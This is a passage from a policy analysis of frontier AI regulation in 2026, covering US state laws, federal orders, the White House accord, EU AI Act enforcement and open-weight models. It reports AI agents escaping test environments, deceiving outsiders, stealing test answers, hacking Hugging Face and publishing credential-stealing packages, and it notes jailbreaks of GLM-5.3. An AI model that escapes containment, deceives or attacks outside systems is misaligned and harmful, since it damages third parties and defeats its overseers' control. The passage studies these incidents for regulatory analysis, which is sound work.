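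The July 2026 incident at AISI would apparently not have met any of these tests, because Mythos 5 deceived an outsider, not Anthropic, and nobody was hurt. The states require a report before anyone has been harmed only when a model deceives its developer. The reporting rules may therefore miss the early warnings most useful for estimating the risk of loss of control.

California's law and New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the text of the amended RAISE Act, both require smaller frontier developers, those with revenue of $500 million or less, to publish basic facts about their models and report incidents. But the fines in both laws apply only to large developers, so a new company with little revenue and a very capable model would not face them.

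SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. A frontier developer may not punish employees who work on serious safety risks for telling the authorities or their managers about a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must give those employees an anonymous way to raise concerns and update them monthly. Employees outside the safety staff have only the protection of California's general whistleblower law.

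### What New York and Illinois add

From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. Unlike a licence, this does not require officials to approve the model. The statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1 percent of the revenue of the smallest company the requirement covers.

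New York's more important addition may be a new office, which developers will fund, within its Department of Financial Services. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the department can adopt whatever rules it needs to implement the act, while California gave its Office of Emergency Services no broad power to write rules. The department could use this power to specify what a safety plan must describe "in detail", a phrase New York added to California's wording. It probably could not require developers to get approval before release, because its rules must implement the act as it stands.

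Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois is the first state to require independent audits. From January 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on site and can restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

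The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied with the law and assess its internal controls. Because the law requires the company to follow its own plan, the audit should show whether the company ran the tests it promised and acted on the results. The auditor doesn't have to judge whether those tests were adequate or whether the model is safe enough to use.

The company also chooses and pays its auditor, as companies do with financial auditors, so the auditor has a reason to keep the company happy. Publishing the report reduces this problem only if readers can learn enough from the redacted version.

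Only the attorney general can enforce Illinois's law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Penalties there, as in California, therefore depend on the priorities of one elected official. New York's act gives private citizens no right to sue over violations, but two public bodies can enforce it. The attorney general can seek the main penalties in court, and the Department of Financial Services can directly fine a developer for a missing or false disclosure statement.

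### Connecticut's narrower law

Connecticut's frontier rules, part of a broad AI act (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026), took effect on 1 October 2026. They use California's thresholds for computing power and revenue but do not require developers to write safety plans (Morrison Foerster, *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law*, 2026). They deal only with whistleblowers and do not require public disclosure, according to Davis Polk's *Connecticut’s AI legislation*.

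According to Holland & Knight (2026), developers must set up anonymous channels for employees, investigate reports of catastrophic risk, act immediately to remove dangers, and report to officers and directors every quarter. These rules add little for a company that already complies with California's law. They could matter more if California's law no longer applied, or for employees in New York, whose RAISE Act has no comparable protection.

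### Federal orders and the accord

President Trump has signed two executive orders that bear directly on existing AI law. The first, Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, targets state AI laws. It directed the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge those laws in court, and it cut off some federal broadband money for states with AI laws that the administration considers onerous, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

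The second, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, deals mainly with what the most capable models can do in cyberattacks. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to develop a classified test of cyber capabilities. The head of the National Security Agency then determines which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. They can also work with officials to choose which partners get it early, so that operators of important systems have time to fix their defences.

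The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence or require approval before release. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) recounts that an earlier draft had a 90-day review period, which the White House shortened after industry objected. Even a thorough review would reveal little about the risk from biological weapons, because the classified test covers only cyber capabilities. In a September letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a coalition complained that the framework for these reviews was confidential and asked the president to release it. Outsiders can't judge how much risk the framework removes if it stays secret.

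The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September 2026. Leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

The one-page accord calls for four layers of control at each company. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including any cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and makes sure the models don't break into systems unintentionally. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an independent auditor or evaluator also checks them. A committee of independent directors receives both sets of findings and sees that the company fixes any problems.

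In some ways, the accord goes further than the state laws. Its outside check is supposed to cover whether the controls work, while Illinois's audit mainly covers compliance. But the accord is not legally enforceable, and it neither appoints a common auditor nor sets a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains. The reports go to the company's own board. A company that quietly dropped its auditor would break a promise that Trump called "morally binding", but would face no penalty under the accord.

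State law could give the accord a little indirect force. SB 53 bars a frontier developer from making materially false statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A large developer that publicly claimed to follow the accord while ignoring it might therefore face a fine in California, though it could avoid the fine by no longer making the claim.

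### Existing powers that could apply to AI

The government can also use laws that Congress did not write for AI models. In June 2026, it used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after concerns that users could get around the models' safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so on 12 June it suspended both models for everyone. According to Slaughter and May, more than a hundred approved American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and the government lifted the order four days later, though restrictions on Mythos remained for organisations outside the United States.

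This was fast, but it is a poor model for a general power to stop dangerous AI. Export controls govern what foreigners can obtain. The order stopped Americans from using the models only because Anthropic couldn't tell its American customers from its foreign ones. A company with good identity checks could have obeyed and kept serving Americans, whether or not the models were safe. Such an order also wouldn't obviously stop a company's American staff from using a model internally, where loss of control might begin.

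Criminal law applies to people who misuse AI. Executive Order 14409 directs prosecutors to prioritize cases in which someone uses AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. This may deter some criminals, but probably not an attacker who expects to die or escape detection. It is also unclear whom prosecutors would charge if an agent broke into a system that nobody had told it to attack.

Liability law lets victims sue for damages. In the United States, they could argue that a developer was negligent or sold a defective product. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act takes away rights people have under other laws. Victims would still have to show the model caused the harm, which would be difficult if an attacker had also used textbooks and other software. The RAISE Act expressly allows a large developer to argue that someone else was responsible. In Europe, a revised Product Liability Directive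 treats software as a product and is due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Under it, victims of a defective product don't have to prove the maker was careless.

The threat of lawsuits gives companies a reason to be careful about accidents they could afford to pay for, but it works less well for the largest harms. At $10 million a life, roughly the value that American agencies use in weighing safety rules, an epidemic that killed 100,000 people would cost $1 trillion. Even if a company worth $100 billion were certain to lose in court, it could pay at most a tenth of that before going bankrupt. Insurance requirements could narrow this gap, but the frontier laws do not impose any.

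### Laws that have not started and laws that may not last

The baseline has to include laws that have passed but not yet taken effect. New York's 72-hour deadline will apply from January, so a federal bill that set the same deadline would add little while New York's law stands.

But federal law could displace, or preempt, some of these state laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the California and New York laws possible prime targets for a federal challenge. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the administration has to persuade the courts or Congress. The Federal Trade Commission has asked for comments on a theory that federal rules already override laws like Colorado's AI Act wherever they conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority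 to preempt state law.

States may also weaken their laws without losing in court. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act, and the state replaced it with a weaker law in May 2026 before any judge ruled, Broadband Breakfast reports. Colorado's law concerned consumer harms, not catastrophes, but a state with a frontier law could do the same. In Europe, the Omnibus shows that lawmakers are willing to postpone duties shortly before they are due to begin.

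An invented example shows how much this affects the value of a new rule. Suppose Congress is considering a law that would require the same audits as Illinois's, also from January 2028, and the analysis covers the ten years from January 2027. Suppose also that, without the federal law, there is a 30 percent chance that a court strikes down the Illinois audits before they start, and that they otherwise last through the period. The baseline then contains an average of 6.3 years of audits (0.7 × 9), and the federal law would add 2.7. An analyst who counted only the laws in force today would credit the federal law with all nine years, while one who assumed that Illinois's law was certain to survive would credit the federal law with none.

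What replaces a state law matters as much as the chance of losing it. A court ruling against Illinois would leave no audits. Some bills in Congress, including the FRONTIER Act, would instead replace state duties with federal ones, which could raise or lower the risk depending on which duties are stricter. Under Illinois's law, a developer may follow a federal standard instead of the state's only if the federal standard includes audits that are about as strict or stricter.

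### Where the existing duties leave gaps

In the table below, "states" means California now, and New York and Illinois as their laws take effect. "Stoppable" means a regulator has explicit power to restrict or withdraw a model because it is dangerous.

| Pathway | Disclosed | Tested | Audited | Stoppable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | EU and states | EU; in the states, by the company's own methods | Illinois from 2028, for compliance | EU |
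| Cyberattacks | EU and states | As above, plus voluntary federal tests | Illinois from 2028, for compliance | EU |
| Loss of control of a released model | EU and states | EU; in the states, by the company's own methods | Illinois from 2028, for compliance | EU |
| Loss of control during internal use | States, mostly in confidence | In the states, by the company's own methods; EU unclear | Illinois from 2028, for compliance | No clear power |
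| Mass manipulation | EU | EU | No | EU |
| Concentration of power | No specific duty | No specific duty | No | No specific power |

The Code of Practice adds outside testing for companies that have signed its safety chapter, and the accord adds outside checks for its six signatories. The table leaves both out of the audit column because they are voluntary. The states' definition of catastrophic risk would cover manipulation only in special cases, such as extortion on a huge scale by an unsupervised model.

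American law is much stronger on disclosure than on stopping a model. If a developer breaks its safety plan, California's SB 53 provides for fines but not for an order to withdraw the model. The state's attorney general might seek such an order under California's general law against unfair business practices, but would have to persuade a judge that the law allows it. The EU could order a company to withdraw a model from the EU market, and the company might then withdraw it everywhere or only in Europe.

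Internal use has the weakest protection of any pathway that the state laws expressly cover. A developer must describe how it manages the danger and send the state summaries of its assessments, but no official clearly has the power to make it stop using the model. The developer also doesn't have to publish a report on a model that it makes available to outsiders mainly for evaluation, because SB 53 doesn't count this as deployment. The version of Mythos 5 that attacked a stranger's software project was with outsiders for evaluation.

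## How companies and regulators have acted under the existing rules

American and European rules both rely heavily on safety plans that companies write for themselves. A company's obligations therefore depend on what it wrote in its plan.

### Safety plans that are hard to break

By the end of 2025, twelve AI companies had published such plans. In December 2025, shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored them for the research group SaferAI in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Their 65 weighted criteria come from industries with longer experience of managing danger, such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's plan scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere's lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company could score 54 percent, three times the median, just by adopting the best commitment that any of the twelve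 had already made on each criterion.

| Part of the plan | Median score | Score with the best existing commitments combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and deciding how much is acceptable | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Assigning responsibility and oversight | 20% | 75% |

Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. The plans often use words like "severe" without specifying how to measure severity. Most companies scored near zero on looking for dangers that nobody has listed yet. For loss of control, they typically described research directions instead of safeguards. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Most plans use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. Several measure a model's risk relative to competitors' models, so standards could slip at every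 company together.

The study checked which commitments the plans contained, not what the companies did, so a low score doesn't mean a company broke a rule or behaved carelessly. Some companies may do more than they promise. The scores also involve judgement, and SaferAI has campaigned for active enforcement of the EU's AI Act. But the plans' vagueness matters for the calculation, because compliance with a vague plan could be close to 1 while its effectiveness is close to 0. If a new law forced companies to make precise promises, measured compliance might fall even as the risk fell.

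### Enforcement in California

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released its model GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), the group argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, found the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law requires so little of companies: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing state law.

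One allegation is weak evidence of how many companies comply. Outsiders can see whether a company has published a plan, but usually not whether its staff followed it, so complaints could be rare because companies comply or because violations go unnoticed.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has moved quickly against visible harm. In January his office sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter over sexualised images made by its chatbot, and by February he was building an AI accountability programme, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). He also opened an investigation into OpenAI after its agents escaped from an internal test in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico,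 mentions general state laws and a binding agreement that OpenAI signed to get its 2025 restructuring approved. The agreement requires an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. California may therefore have more power over OpenAI through this one-off agreement than through the state's frontier AI law.

### Why the reporting duties did not clearly cover the hack

OpenAI may not have had to tell any American state about the Hugging Face hack. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the definition of a critical safety incident that California, New York and Illinois share. The only category in that definition that could apply without injury or huge damage is the one for models that deceive their developer, and it has three conditions.

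The model must have used deception to get around its developer's controls. OpenAI's agents bypassed their restrictions to steal the answers to the test, but the early public accounts didn't show whether they tried to hide it. The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to provoke it. This condition is arguably met, because OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and did not intend them to escape. The incident must also demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think this condition is the hardest to meet, since the hack injured nobody and cost little money. A company may need to investigate fully before it can judge any of these points, but one purpose of a report is to give officials grounds to investigate.

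Even a report that the law did require could be very short. LawAI, which also published Arnold and Llerena's analysis, notes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that a report under SB 53 needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a brief description. SB 53 doesn't let California's Office of Emergency Services demand a technical investigation or a follow-up, so officials might never learn how secure the test environment was or how long the agents were active before anyone noticed. A coalition of 15 states had to ask OpenAI for transparency, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

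The European duty is unclear for other reasons. The AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI argues that the hack could plausibly count only as harm to property, and property here seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches and give the example of a model copying its own weights out of a secure environment. That example suggests a breach can count when the model is the attacker, but the guidelines do not bind the courts.

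It is also unclear how far the Act covers unreleased models, which matters because an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release did most of the hacking. The other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, went on sale on 9 July, after the incident had begun. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement brought the whole incident within the Act, including the internal model's part. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI might have had no duty to report.

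OpenAI reported the hack to the EU's AI Office, but it did not report an incident in May, when its agents flooded the software registry RubyGems with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. One difference is that Hugging Face had announced the breach five days before OpenAI revealed that its agents were responsible, so OpenAI had reason to expect that its role would come out. Two incidents are too few to establish a pattern, but they are consistent with a company reporting what others would discover anyway.

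### The AI Office's first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained enforcement powers, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had reported the requests by 26 August. A company that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine under Article 101.

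The Commission said it had contacted more than 30 companies, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Mondaq reports that the requests to these 30 or so companies were about copyright and training data, so the number overstates how closely the Commission was examining catastrophic risk. The Commission sent separate requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring to developers of some of the most advanced models.

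In October the AI Office began looking into the summer's incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organisations during tests, had already handed over documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that the office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Among other things, the office asks developers of the most advanced models whether they run the models in environments they can't escape.

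On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. By then, more than four months had passed since the incidents became public. In Gan's main scenario, the most dangerous stretch of the takeoff lasts about three months, so an investigation at this pace could start before that stretch and finish after it.

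The proceedings would also have to settle whether the Act applies to testing. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, say that it doesn't. The Commission's spokesman replied that the Commission can enforce the Act from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU market, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* was more cautious, saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they apply once a model gets out and affects the market. On either account, the Commission could use this power only after something had gone wrong. Another possible route, according to Bloomberg's sources, is to treat the incidents as a failure to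 assess risk properly during internal research.

The office has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Soares reports that the Commission has asked for 38 more posts in the 2027 budget. A study by the group Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the office should concentrate its staff on the few companies with the most capable models. That seems sensible for catastrophic risk, although it would leave companies with slightly less capable models largely unsupervised.

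### The June suspension and improvised licensing

The United States has no federal frontier AI law, but it made the fastest intervention of the year. After the export-control order of 12 June, Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for everyone. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Associated Press (2026) called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to the most advanced models. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* (Washington Examiner) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the order after the company added safeguards. Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

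In 18 days the government had stopped two leading models and got changes to them. Anthropic obeyed even though this meant cutting off every customer. This suggests that an American company will comply with a direct order even when doing so badly hurts its business, which is useful evidence for the compliance factor in a law that lets officials issue such orders. It is much weaker evidence that companies will meet standing duties that nobody checks from day to day.

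Officials have also got results by asking, without issuing an order. In the spring, the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos. According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, the White House had no specific authority to block a model and no defined threshold for doing so. Anthropic could in theory have refused, but that would have worsened an already poor relationship with the government. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the arrangement "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". He said this before the June order, which had a basis in export law but still gave other developers no general safety standard to meet. Sobhan reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

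The baseline should therefore include some chance that the US government would stop a dangerous model without a new law. A bill that creates a formal power to stop models would make a difference only when officials would otherwise have lacked the authority or the will to act. Such a bill could also take power away from agencies. Anthropic's draft would leave suspensions to a federal judge and bar agencies from ordering them, according to The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Court-ordered suspensions would be more predictable than what happened in June, but probably slower.

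The government can also use its leverage against a company's own safeguards. In March the Defense Department removed Anthropic from its supply chain after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. LawAI reports that a federal appeals court upheld the decision and that Anthropic has asked for a rehearing. In a related case, a district judge concluded that the government had retaliated against the company for its criticism. Companies under such pressure learn to do what officials want, which may or may not make their models safer.

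### Separating the effect of law from voluntary conduct

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). No regulator ordered either pause, so by default both count as voluntary conduct in the baseline, not as a benefit of existing law.

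But the law may have influenced them indirectly. The Commission gained the power to fine OpenAI on 2 August, about two weeks before the first pause, and California's investigation was under way before the second. OpenAI also had reasons to pause that were unrelated to regulators, including the danger itself and the embarrassment of another escape, so the timing alone can't show which reason mattered.

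A comparison group would help isolate a law's effect. In an invented example, developers that keep their research models off the internet account for 50 percent of the risk covered by a new containment law before it takes effect and 90 percent afterwards. If the figure for similar developers outside the law rose from 50 to 75 percent over the same months, because the incidents had alarmed everyone, the law added only 15 of the 40 points. Economists call this method difference in differences. It assumes the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the law, which is hard to defend when there are only a handful of frontier developers and most are subject to several of the same laws.

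The law's effect is easier to see when a regulator demands more than a company has already volunteered. The best example is the October requests. OpenAI and Anthropic had already chosen which documents to hand over, so anything new in their formal replies is probably due to the AI Act. The effect of the duty to publish a safety plan is harder to see, because twelve companies had published plans before SB 53 took effect. For them, the law mainly makes it harder to abandon the plan or lie about it.

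Access to models is harder to classify. OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model before August, while Anthropic declined an invitation to discuss Mythos with members of the European Parliament, reportedly because it came at short notice. According to IAPP, the Commission's spokesman then said the Commission would secure access to Mythos, if needed, once its powers began. The New Indian Express reports that it took the EU months to test the model after the American export order. European law might have given the Commission access sooner if American law had not obstructed it.

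### Does voluntary practice already do most of the work?

Someone who thinks companies will be careful without tighter rules can point to a good deal of evidence. The leading companies wrote safety plans before any law required them, and most of the relevant ones have signed the EU's Code of Practice, according to the European Commission. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their summer incidents before the incidents became public and before the Commission could fine anyone. OpenAI paused training without being ordered to and in August asked California to add rules to SB 53, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. A company that loses control of its own agents risks losing customers and staff,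 so it has reason to be careful anyway. On this view, more law would mostly add paperwork, and it might make companies less candid if each disclosure led to an investigation.

The counterargument is that companies choose when to be careful and can change their minds. Stelling and colleagues found that some had weakened their plans without a clear justification. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face hack but not the RubyGems incident, and the AI Office found the voluntary documents inadequate. The pauses also came after safeguards had failed. Most of the examples come from two companies under intense public scrutiny, and if most of the remaining risk comes from less careful developers, the good conduct of these two is a poor guide to it. Companies may also take some "voluntary" measures only because they expect regulation if they behave badly.

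The reply seems stronger on information and on the less careful companies. The first view is more convincing on how the leading companies respond to an obvious emergency, since OpenAI stopped training in September without waiting for a regulator. But a pause of eleven days or two weeks sets a company back far less than the delay of a year or more in some proposals, and no company has yet shown that it would voluntarily accept such a delay while its rivals kept going.

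## Developers and models beyond the reach of American and European law

No American or European regulator can inspect a laboratory in Beijing or recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. How much this limits a law depends on how far the models it doesn't cover lag behind the ones it does.

### How far behind the outsiders are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high on a broad index of tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November.

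The gap is wider for cyberattacks. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scores as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.3's predecessor was four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven on long simulated attacks. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models in general, open or closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14.

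These comparisons use models that the public can buy or download. American companies have stronger models that they haven't released, so the gap to the true frontier is larger than the comparisons show. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, also suspects that the earlier Kimi K3 did better on tests than in practical work. But AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

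Few people could run the largest open models at home. Kimi K3 needs about 1.5 terabytes of memory, and one recommended set-up uses at least 64 AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. An attacker could rent the chips, but the cloud company might notice. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated in August 2025 that models that fit on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. For a lone attacker who wants complete privacy, the relevant lag behind the frontier may therefore be closer to a year than to three months.

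### How long a rule can keep a capability scarce

Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview in April 2026 gave selected defenders a head start of a few months. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis published by Anthropic. About five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which could also build complete cyberattacks on its own. Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests.

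Anthropic competes with Z.ai and so has an interest in making it look careless, but others have found similar problems. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a finding by the research group SaferAI that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks it was given.

A legal order to keep Mythos Preview restricted would therefore have kept its cyber capability scarce for about five months. A flaw fixed during those months stays fixed, so Uren (2026) went too far in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, which argued as early as June that progress in open models had made the question of who should have access moot. But a fix protects users only once they install it. In an October test, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that were public but not yet installed into working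 attacks, at roughly $1,000 each. The same few months would help less against a biological attack, since nobody can build a vaccine factory that quickly.

The lag gives a rough estimate of reach. Suppose that misuse risk doubles every year as models improve, and that attackers who can't use closed models switch to open ones that are 6.5 months behind. They would then pose the risk that the best models posed 6.5 months ago, which is 69 percent of today's (2^(−6.5/12)). Even a perfect rule on closed models could reach only the other 31 percent. With a three-month lag, its reach would be 16 percent. If the risk doubled every six months instead, a 6.5-month lag would give a reach of 53 percent, because the newest capabilities would account for more of the risk. If open models could already do everything an attacker needed, and further progress added no risk, the reach would be zero.

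The doubling times are invented, but the calculation shows that the reach figures in the earlier example, 0.6 for biological weapons and 0.7 for cyberattacks, are high for a rule that binds only closed models. Replacing both with 0.31 lowers the net benefit of the whole package from 0.335 to 0.182 percentage points. Extending the rule to American open-weight developers would add little as long as the best Chinese open model remains ahead of the best American one.

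### The China objection

If the United States slowed its companies and China did not follow, Chinese developers might take the lead within months. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, has said the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China", as quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Sacks argued that the United States must not let excessive regulation slow it down, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

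Part of the worry is about power, and would remain even if Chinese AI were perfectly safe. The objection also applies to accidental catastrophe, because tighter rules might let less careful developers take the lead, which could offset the reduction in risk from the rules.

Some supporters of a slowdown accept much of this. In an essay quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Dario Amodei writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. If the answer is always "larger", the objection rules out every slowdown, whatever the measurements show. Qian also thinks people overrate China's other advantages. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity can't make up for missing chips.

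Epoch AI's comparison of data centres supports that point. Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to a November 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The Horinger site has the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects will rise to 141,000 by early 2028. Colossus 2 will also grow, and the gap will not close this decade, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*.

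About 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. China's shortage of computing power makes it harder for the country to train a model that surpasses the American ones, but does much less to stop people from running a model whose weights are already public.

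### Would China slow down too?

The reply to the objection is that Chinese companies are close behind American ones partly because they draw on their work. In distillation, a developer trains its model on another model's outputs, which is cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. Companies can also copy published methods, hire people who know unpublished ones, or steal model weights. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* calls all this "drafting", after the way a cyclist saves energy by riding behind the leader. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting.

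*United States vs China* (Heffernan 2026) summarises a similar estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The institute estimates that an American advantage of about 16 to one in training compute would imply a lead of 13 months, and that distillation removes roughly half of that lead. ChinaTalk's article builds on the institute's work, so the two estimates are not independent.

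The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China in AI capability by four to eight months, and that China would need a year to catch up if American development halted. If the lead is six months, this implies that Chinese progress would continue at about half its present speed after a halt. The table compares this case with one in which Chinese progress doesn't slow.

| Length of American halt | If China keeps its present speed | If China slows to half speed |
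|---|---|---|
| 3 months | US ahead by 3 months | US ahead by 4.5 months |
| 6 months | Level | US ahead by 3 months |
| 12 months | China ahead by 6 months | Level |
| 18 months | China ahead by 12 months | China ahead by 3 months |

On these numbers, the dispute matters most for delays of six months to a year. With a shorter delay, the United States would stay ahead even if China didn't slow down, and with a longer one it would lose its lead even if China did. But short delays can add up. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model is allowed to help train its successors would total 8 to 12 months over four generations, if none of the waits overlapped with other work.

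Most rules would also slow companies down less than a halt would. ChinaTalk expects limits on computing power or on the use of AI in AI research to reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Each step up in capability takes several times more computing power than the last, so losing a large share of its chips would set a company back less than one might expect.

Holding finished models back from the public for longer might not reduce a company's lead over Chinese developers, because they would have to wait longer for a model to copy. But the danger inside the laboratory would remain, since the company could keep using its newest model for research.

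Theft could turn the objection into an argument for slowing down. The AI Futures Project argues that American companies are far from secure against a determined government, so if they race to superhuman AI, China might get it almost immediately afterwards. Slowing down while improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead when it matters most. How much theft has already helped Chinese developers is unknown, because successful thieves have good reason to hide what they have done.

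### What evidence would settle it

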